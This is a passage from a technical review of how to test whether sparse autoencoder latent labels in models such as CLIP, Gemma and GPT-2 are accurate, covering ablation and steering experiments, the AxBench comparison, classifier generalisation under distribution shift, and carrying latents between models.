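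Klotz and colleagues also computed the correlation between the matching score and the TAPAScore across SAEs of different designs and sizes. On birds, it was positive for every matching method and highest for groups of latents chosen by matching pursuit with $\beta = 0.5$. On COCO scenes, it was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. A researcher therefore cannot choose an SAE by its matching score and assume that its latents will respond to the concepts. Because the correlations are across whole SAEs, they do not show whether better-matched labels within one SAE are more trustworthy.

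### Changing the latent itself

None of these tests shows whether CLIP or DINOv2 uses the latents. To find out, a researcher has to change a latent's value, pass the result to the rest of the model and observe the output.

Let $x$ be the model's activations, $z_j$ the value of latent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the SAE's reconstruction error, then replace $z_j$ with a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add the error back. Everything except latent $j$ cancels, which leaves

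$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j.$$

Adding the error back matters because the output might otherwise change simply because the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

Removal sets $\alpha$ to zero:

$$x' = x - z_j\,d_j.$$

If $Y_c$ is the model's score for outputs that involve concept $c$, the effect of removal is the average of $Y_c(x) - Y_c(x')$. The researcher has to measure it on inputs where the latent fires, since elsewhere $z_j$ is already zero and removing it changes nothing. A large effect shows that the output depends on the latent, but a small effect is ambiguous because other latents may carry the same information, as they do when a concept has split.

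Writing in a value uses two examples, a source $s$ and a target $t$. The researcher runs the model on the source but gives the latent the value it has on the target:

$$x_s' = x_s + \big(z_j(x_t) - z_j(x_s)\big)\,d_j.$$

If the source is a plain bird and the target a striped one, the model's prediction for the plain bird should move towards species with striped bellies. Such a shift can show that the latent is sufficient to change the prediction, at least in that context. The latent takes the inserted value on a real photograph, but that value may be unusual in combination with the source's other activations.

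Dose response repeats the intervention at several strengths. If $m_j$ is the latent's highest observed activation and $\alpha$ now stands for a multiple of it, then

$$R_c(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[Y_c(x_i + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j) - Y_c(x_i)\Big]$$

is the average change in the concept over $N$ inputs. If the label describes the latent's effect, the concept should become more prominent as $\alpha$ increases, at least until the push is strong enough to damage the output. A single strength can miss the effect or show only the damage. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the example of a latent in Gemma 2 that promotes the word "hair". A weak push had no visible effect on a story about a woman in the distance. A moderate one produced a girl with messy hair, and a strong one made the model repeat "hair" over and over.

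Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods in *AXBENCH* and found that stronger steering made models follow instructions less well with every method. As strength increased, the intended concept became more prominent and then less so in earlier layers, but mostly kept increasing in later ones. The best strength also varied by concept, so testing every latent at the same strength would make some look useless.

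### Controls for interventions

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output. A removal experiment therefore needs control latents that fire about as often and as strongly as the latent being tested. Without them, a frequently active latent could look important just because removing it changes more of the activations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* included control latents with similar firing rates in its removal test for this reason.

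The researcher should also measure the effect on an unrelated concept. Let $E_{j,c}$ be the effect of changing latent $j$ on its named concept and $E_{j,u}$ its effect on an unrelated one. If $\bar{E}_c$ and $\bar{E}_u$ are the average effects of the control latents, then

$$\text{specific effect} = (E_{j,c} - E_{j,u}) - (\bar{E}_c - \bar{E}_u).$$

Suppose removing the "striped belly" latent lowers the model's scores for striped species by 1.2 and for orange species by 0.3, while removing control latents lowers them by 0.4 and 0.3. The striped scores fall by 0.9 more than the orange scores in the first case and by 0.1 more in the second, so the specific effect is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. This subtraction removes general damage and any tendency for striped species' scores to fall more easily than others. It cannot separate stripes from a close correlate, so the unrelated concepts should include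 some whose scores would fall if the label were wrong.

For steering, the output also has to remain usable. Wu and colleagues have a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads as fluent text ($F$). They combine the ratings with the harmonic mean,

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}},$$

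and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while raising a "China" latent, and got a guide to Beijing. The response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0 overall. With an "alcohol" latent raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

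The overall score is suitable for someone who wants a useful response, but the concept rating tests a label better. The guide to Beijing is strong evidence that the latent promotes China. Neither measure covers unrelated concepts, so a latent that added both baseball and football to responses could still get the top score for the label "baseball".

The language model's ratings can also be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen found a response to a "Spain" latent that contained a comment in Spanish, and another to a "training" latent that repeated "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The language model gave both responses 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to rate some aspects of the responses more generously than the language model did, but there was no clear evidence that this favoured one steering method over another.

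### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues use "input features" for latents that mainly capture patterns in the input, and "output features" for latents that have an understandable effect on the output.

To tell them apart, they first find out which words a latent's decoder direction favours. They pass the direction straight to the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and take the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the latent's list $L$. They then collect the set $T$ of tokens on which the latent activates most strongly, using between 20 and 100 texts. The input score is the share of these tokens that are on the list:

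$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly raise the latent. They find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest as the next word. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$Q = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = Q_{\text{after}} - Q_{\text{before}}.$$

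The score is high when raising the latent makes a word on its list a likely next word. Computing the score requires no labelled examples, and one run of the model per latent is enough because the listed words are very unlikely after a neutral prompt.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In roughly the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both. The "hair" latent had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, so none of the tokens that activated it most strongly was on its list. A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Raising its activation moderately had no clear effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word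 had been "primary".

A latent can be a good detector and still have a low input score. The score counts only tokens on the list of words the latent promotes, so a latent that tracked sarcasm perfectly could score zero. F1 against ground truth instead measures whether the latent responds to the concept in its label.

High output scores predicted better steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many words from a latent's list appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. However, the output score and the word count use the same word lists, so some agreement is guaranteed. It would be a stronger test to judge the steered text against a separate description of the concept, as Wu and colleagues do.

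### Good descriptions and good steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Their interpretability score is how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict which texts activate it. For steering, they applied the ratings of Wu and colleagues to 100 latents per SAE. They then compared every pair of SAEs. If $A$ pairs have the same order on both scores and $B$ have opposite orders, Kendall's rank correlation, ignoring ties, is

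$$\tau = \frac{A-B}{A+B}.$$

The correlation was about 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and negative but not significantly so among those with about 520.

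Wang and colleagues next selected latents by how much raising each one changed the model's confidence in its next word. This increased the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 for Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.233 and 0.255, respectively. The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of their method, because they tried several subsets of latents and kept the one that steered best.

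Their analysis does not quite support their conclusion that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the best latents. The correlation of −0.07 is between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection, so SAEs with better descriptions could gain no more than others and still steer better afterwards. The 0.3 figure also compares SAEs rather than latents, so a researcher cannot use it to estimate how likely a particular well-described latent is to steer well.

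*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents, and steering did not improve steadily under any of them as more of the top-ranked latents were used. Replacing half of the top-ranked latents with randomly drawn lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering. A group of latents that detects a concept well may therefore steer poorly.

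### The AxBench dispute

The best-known evidence against steering with SAEs comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are descriptions of SAE latents that language models had written for the website Neuronpedia. For each concept, a language model generated texts with the concept and texts that used related words in another sense, which made detection harder. To test steering, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They chose the strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

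They compared SAE latents with several methods that use labelled examples. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, a method they introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights. For prompting, they told the model to include the concept. The table gives averages over the layers.

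| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent with its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

In the last two rows, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept instead of relying on the existing description. Many of the original latents were poor detectors of the concepts in their descriptions, but the same SAEs contained much better ones. Even the best latents did only about as well as a classifier that counts words.

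Better detection did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' results, because the descriptions tend to be about particular words rather than broader ideas.

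Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

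They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they selected any latents. Compared with their own unselected latents, selection raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by 21 per cent at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or unstable ratings could explain the rest of the improvement. Selection also drops every concept whose latent has a low output score, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The selected latents therefore steer well for some concepts, but the others still need another method.

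In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench by testing latents that they had labelled with Stack Exchange tags, using calibrated F1 to match the two. They kept only latent-tag pairs in which the latent's output score exceeded 0.001, then took the 50 best matches from each forum. For each latent, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions and used cross-validation to keep the choice of strength separate from the scoring. They tested two layers of Gemma 2 9B and tuned the method on only one.

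With labels from several of the forums, steering was about as good as the LoRA result Wu and colleagues reported. Prompting was better overall, but the latents came close to it on the concept rating alone, which is good evidence that their labels describe what they do to the output. The method did not transfer to a Llama model with a different collection of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer that model well.

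The comparison with LoRA is loose because the two studies used different concepts. Wu and colleagues trained LoRA on their own concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used short tags such as "baseball" and only the latents that matched them best. Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". LoRA might have improved too if trained on the simpler concepts.

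### What explains the improvement

Better labels, better latents and better strengths could each have raised the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen do not say how much of the gain came from each, but their comparisons give some indication.

With Neuronpedia's descriptions kept, the latents that the method selected still steered better than random ones, even without the output score. Adding that score improved steering only modestly. Choosing latents that match a popular tag therefore seems to find ones that steer well.

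The tags probably helped in two ways. A tag may fit the latent better than its old description did, and a short tag is easier to include in a response. Prompting does not involve the latents, so its improvement must come from the concepts being easier. But the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating was much smaller than for random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions, so easier concepts cannot be the whole explanation. Selection may explain some of that difference.

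There is little evidence that choosing a strength for each latent made much difference. Jørgensen and Hansen present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, state that they chose the strength separately for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did test more strengths on more instructions, which makes their choice of strengths more reliable. But when they tested random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions, their results were broadly in line with those of Wu and colleagues.

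The two studies also used different interventions. Wu and colleagues added a multiple of the decoder direction, while Jørgensen and Hansen fixed the latent at a chosen value. This difference is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues also tried fixing the value and got a lower average score, 0.088 compared with 0.165 for adding.

### Comparison with supervised features

AxBench uses a language model to judge free text. The indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 must complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary", allows a more exact test because each edit has a known correct result. Makelov and colleagues take a sentence $s$ and a sentence $t$ that differs only in one attribute, such as the name that should come next. They replace the relevant activations for $s$ with those for $t$ to see what the model would predict after a perfect edit, then measure how often a smaller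 edit leads to the same prediction.

With their supervised dictionary, an edit swaps one vector for another:

$$a' = a_s - u_{\text{next}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{next}=\text{Anna}}.$$

This gave the same prediction as the perfect edit more than 80 per cent of the time. The test was often uninformative for one attribute, the repeated name, because even the perfect edit usually left the prediction unchanged.

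An SAE may not have one latent per name, so Makelov and colleagues allow it to change up to $k$ latents. They search for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to write in from the second sentence, so that the result is as close as possible to the target activation:

$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i\in R} z_i(s)\,d_i + \sum_{i\in A} z_i(t)\,d_i - a_t \Big\rVert, \qquad |R\cup A|\le k.$$

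The search ignores labels, so an SAE can do well even if nobody can say what its latents mean. With SAEs trained on sentences from this task, editing up to six latents could change which name came first and, to a small extent, the next name. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents, and some edits replaced nearly everything the SAE had reconstructed. Changing that much is close to copying the whole activation, so success is weak evidence about individual latents.

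As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with fixed, random decoder directions on the task's sentences. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, but about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on web text. The test therefore gave no evidence that the directions learned from web text were more useful for these edits than the fixed random directions in SAEs trained on the task's sentences.

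They then repeated the edits using only the latents whose labels had the highest F1 for the attribute. With the SAEs trained on the task, this worked almost as well as the search without labels. Removing the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 also took away much of the model's ability to do the task. In this case, the latents whose labels agreed with ground truth were ones the model uses.

The SAEs had no good latents for some concepts that the model relied on. At one point in GPT-2, both names influence the prediction, but the SAEs learned many clear latents for the next name and few for the repeated one. The supervised vectors for the next name were slightly larger. When Makelov and colleagues shrank those vectors in the activations and retrained the SAEs, more latents for the repeated name appeared. A small difference in size can therefore keep an SAE from learning good latents for a concept,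 and a researcher who tested only the latents would underestimate what the model uses.

The gap between SAEs and supervised features later narrowed. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) followed up an early version of this work by comparing SAE designs more systematically on the same task. With a simple rule for choosing which SAEs to edit, SAE latents performed on par with the supervised dictionaries, and TopK SAEs almost matched them in edit quality. Much of the original shortfall on this task therefore came from the particular SAEs the researchers had used.

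## Carrying a label to new data or another model

The tests so far show how a latent behaves on one dataset in one model. Researchers often want to use its label beyond that setting, for example by running the latent on new data, moving it into another model, or applying a classifier built on several latents to a new task.

A label still holds on new data if the latent's recall and false-alarm rate stay about the same. For it to hold in another model, the latent has to respond to the same concept in that model's activations. Steering also requires the latent to affect the output in the same way. For a classifier, how strongly each latent responds to the concept and which latents fire together must also stay fixed, because the classifier's weights and threshold depend on both.

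### A rarer concept or a changed meaning

Suppose a researcher runs the "striped belly" latent on a new archive and finds that only 10 per cent of its firings are correct, down from 53 per cent. Striped bellies may be rarer in the archive, or the latent may behave differently on the birds it contains:

| | Original photographs | Stripes are rarer | Latent behaves differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
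| Striped birds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firings on striped birds | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| Firings on other birds | 70 | 706 | 270 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With base rate $\pi$, recall $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When the base rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, precision falls to 0.10, even though the latent has not changed. The label still describes the latent, but anyone who takes a single firing as proof of a striped belly will be wrong nine times out of ten.

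In the last column, the latent is still the same function of the image, but the images have changed. If it really detects striped sparrows, for example, it will miss most striped birds in an archive where few of them are sparrows. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines covariate shift as this kind of change in the distribution of inputs, and distinguishes it from a change in the labels given to the same inputs, as when the archive's annotators count streaks as stripes.

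A small labelled sample can tell a rarer concept from a changed meaning. The researcher checks 100 of the firings and also collects 50 striped birds from the archive without using the latent. In both cases, about 10 of the 100 firings will be correct. But the latent will fire on about 40 of the 50 striped birds if stripes are merely rarer, and on about 15 if its behaviour has changed. The base rate then follows, because counting how often the latent fires needs no labels:

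$$\pi = \frac{\text{share of photographs on which the latent fires} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

This gives $0.00786 \times 0.10 / 0.80 \approx 0.1$ per cent in the first case and $0.03 \times 0.10 / 0.30 = 1$ per cent in the second. Finding the 50 striped birds is the hard part. Searching captions for "striped" is quick, but it favours birds with conspicuous stripes, which the latent probably detects more reliably.

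Researchers who build their own test data can hold the label's base rate fixed. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), the training environment strongly predicts the label, and the test data weaken, remove or reverse that correlation without changing how common the label is. A change in the base rate therefore can't explain any loss of accuracy.

### One latent, several readings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* gives an early example of a label that depends on the dataset. One BERT neuron seemed to respond to song titles in questions from the website Quora. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most reported dated events, such as an air battle in September 1940. In novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

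This neuron was typical. The researchers drew sentences from four collections and had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special.

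The main explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along a direction can therefore share a topic that has little to do with the direction itself. Some directions did have a more general meaning. Within any one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 23 to 30 per cent of word–neuron pairs. This happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

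SAE latents can also have labels that hold only for some inputs. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this by keeping a sentence's meaning fixed while changing its language or script. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one exactly into the other. Karne used 300 sentences and latents from Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. Their labels on Neuronpedia had to describe content, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the sentence:

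| Version | Misses at layer 16 (%) | Misses at layer 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Russian | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8 | 25.6 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3 | 34.6 |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly a selection effect, because every latent had to fire on English and Russian to be included. Neither this selection nor a difference in meaning can explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training data, which fits the order of the results.

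These figures show that the latents fire inconsistently on the same meaning. They are not quite error rates for the labels, because Karne checked that each label described some content, but not that the sentence had that content. The results were much the same without the check on labels. A reader can't tell from a label like "Olympic athletes" that the latent may miss a Serbian sentence about an Olympic athlete.

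*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in Gemma 2 9B. A latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. In tests on 15 other languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation. A narrower label, such as "the English phrase *living room*", would be accurate.

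### Classifiers on shifted data

There was some reason to hope that classifiers built on a few SAE latents would transfer better than linear probes. A probe on the full activations can use many small correlations that happen to hold in the training data, whereas a few well-chosen latents might capture only the concept.

For eight of their 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained each classifier on ordinary examples and tested it on 300 altered ones. Three test sets were in another language, three changed the names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two contained harder examples of grammar and logical entailment. The classifiers trained on SAE latents often generalised worse than logistic regression on the full activations.

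The latents might have tracked spurious correlations, or the right concept only in its original form. To find out, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions were. Dropping the less relevant latents improved AUROC on the altered examples by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so spurious latents were not the main problem. The "living room" latent responded to the right topic, but in only one language.

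Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, obtained a similar result for harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) that did not appear in training. Linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the prompts from other datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

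Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and it too was significantly worse on the shifted prompts. The SAE had therefore lost some of the relevant information, which no choice of latents could recover. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the researchers used SAE latents to find and remove spurious formatting differences in the data that the probes might otherwise have relied on.

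Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that most such comparisons may underestimate SAEs because they use clean labels and little distribution shift. This objection is weaker for the two tests above, which both deliberately introduced a shift, but together they cover only nine tasks.

Linear probes do not always win. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They chose latents using 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable from the passage. On similar questions, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. They then tested both on four other datasets:

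- On another set of questions about passages, a few latents matched the probe.
- On equations, which were unanswerable if they contained an unknown variable, several latents and the probe did well at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20.
- On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.
- On questions about people's ages, answerable only if the person was a celebrity, some latents did fairly well at layer 31 but the probe did badly.

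Heindrich and colleagues also searched each dataset separately and, for each one, found latents with over 80 per cent accuracy. So the SAE had useful latents for every dataset, but they were often not the ones found using the original questions. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on the original kind of question, but on other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. One possible reason is that "answerable" covers several concepts, since noticing an undefined variable has little in common with recognising an actor's name.

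Work from 2026 has not settled which approach transfers better. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a change to SAE training substantially improves classifiers on shifted data, but probes on the original activations still do better. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for language proficiency lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on texts from other collections, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. In *Legible Failures* (2026), however, a fixed probe kept an advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models tested, under each of three changes: new vocabulary, new distracting text and more interference.

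A latent can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data pair concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Even SAEs trained with the correct values of the concepts failed to reconstruct the missing combination. Similarly, a latent tested on striped sparrows and plain gulls may fail on a striped gull.

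### Moving a latent into another model

The simplest case is a fine-tuned version of the same model. Its activations have the same dimensions, so a researcher can apply the original SAE unchanged. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites two tests of this. Kissane and colleagues replaced activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an SAE's reconstructions. An SAE trained on the original model preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat version's ability to predict the next token, and one trained on the chat version preserved 99.01 per cent. For an early Gemma model, however, the original SAE reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

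Galichin and colleagues compared models from three families and found that the original SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8 per cent worse, and that the latents stayed relevant but fired in different patterns. The change in firing matters more for labels than the worse reconstruction. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the original SAEs to fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B to find the latents that fine-tuning disrupted. Since the SAE stays the same, any change in firing on the same text comes from the model. But that change alone doesn't show whether the latent's old description still fits.

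Tsatsos did re-test the label, but for linear probes, not SAE latents. He trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones with similar alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat version and a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

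A rotation can be harmless because a probe measures only one component of the activations. If the classes remain far apart along that component, the ranking hardly changes. But the label "unsafe" was only partly right, because on the prompts from other sources the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sounded harmful. A probe can therefore transfer well and still keep the faults it had in the original model.

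Models with different architectures need a map between their activation spaces. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, run the same text through a small model $A$ and a larger model $B$ and learn two maps, one in each direction. Training penalises the errors of each map and any failure of the two to undo each other. To use $A$'s SAE in $B$, they map $B$'s activations $x_B$ down to $A$, apply the SAE and map the result back up:

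$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(M_{\downarrow}x_B + b_{\downarrow}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_B = M_{\uparrow}(W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\uparrow}.$$

The downward map affects when a latent fires in $B$, and the upward map determines what the latent adds to $B$'s activations. A label could therefore still describe when the latent fires but no longer describe its effect in steering, or the reverse.

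SAEs carried from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left between 21 and 42 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. This was better than random but clearly worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues found the carried SAE more useful as a starting point for further training. In a pair of Pythia models, starting from it reduced the computation needed by 30 to 50 per cent. Further training can change what the latents respond to, so labels from the small model need another test afterwards.

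Some of their other tests did use labelled examples. They chose latents for eight classification tasks in a small Pythia model and used the same latents in a larger one. With newly fitted classifier weights, these latents did almost as well as latents from the larger model's own SAE. With the old classifier weights, they still beat random latents on most of the tasks. This comes close to re-testing a label, especially when the classifier uses only one latent, but the latents were chosen for the tasks and did not already have names.

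Individual latents also vary widely around these averages. Chen and colleagues measured how similarly each latent contributed to the next-token predictions of two GPT-2 models. Latents for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while latents for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Most concept labels are about meaning, so a good average score is weak evidence that any particular label will transfer.

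Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared detection and steering across models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and then carried over directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. A carried probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97, a carried probe that keeps 81 per cent scores 0.88. Carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own direction. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

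Two details weaken the contrast. The target's own probes had almost perfect scores, which raises the percentages for the carried probes, and on a scale without this ceiling probes did better in 9 of the 12. The maps also explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variation on texts about the two concepts, compared with 48 to 70 per cent on neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps. A map's accuracy on general text is also a poor guide to how well it carries a particular concept.

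A direction mapped from one model to another can steer the target model even when it does not closely match that model's own direction for the concept. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found this for emotions in models that process images and text, although mapping did not help every pair of models. Successful steering, whether within one model or across models, does not show that a latent with the same name will detect the concept.

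### Re-testing in the new setting

Most of these measurements don't test the label itself. Reconstruction scores cover all the latents together, and steering tests cover only effects on the output. Before relying on a carried label, the researcher should run labelled examples from the target data through the target model and recompute the confusion matrix. It makes sense to keep the old threshold at first, because the matrix will then show whether every activation has moved above or below it, which can happen without changing AUROC. A researcher who sets a new threshold should choose it on one set of examples and score it on another.

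If the latent does badly, a linear probe trained on the target data can again show whether the information is there. If it is, the researcher can look for a better latent or use the probe instead. If the probe also fails, the model may no longer distinguish striped bellies, or the new labels may be unreliable. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for distinguishing a language model's correct answers from its incorrect ones transferred poorly between datasets. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset could still do well, which shows that the information was still present but its relation to the activations had changed.

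Anyone who plans to steer also has to repeat the intervention in the target model, with its own controls. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares each mapped direction with the target model's own direction, a random direction and a map fitted to shuffled concepts, and tests only concepts that were not used to fit the map. The steering strength that worked in the original model is unlikely to suit the target. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class activation variance of about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a push that transforms Llama's output could have no noticeable effect in Gemma. The test also has to use the concept the researcher wants to steer. When Chen and colleagues carried over directions that make a model answer in a particular language, some worked about as well as the target model's own and others had almost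 no effect.

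## Showing labels to people and letting them correct concepts

When a bird-identification app shows "striped belly" beside its guess at the species, the user will probably conclude that the bird has a striped belly and that the app relied on this. If it shows other concepts but not this one, the user may conclude that the belly is plain. Each conclusion can be wrong for a different reason.

A latent's precision is the fraction of birds shown with its label that the label fits. The "striped belly" latent has a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the birds shown with that label would not have striped bellies.

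Recall determines how much the user can learn from a missing label. With base rate $\pi$, recall $h$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that a bird has stripes although the latent did not fire is

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that half of the user's photographs show striped bellies and the false-alarm rate is 0.7 per cent. If recall is 0.80, a missing label lowers the probability of stripes from 50 to 17 per cent. If recall is 0.30, the probability falls only to 41 per cent, so the user learns very little. When stripes are rare, most birds without the label will have plain bellies because most birds do.

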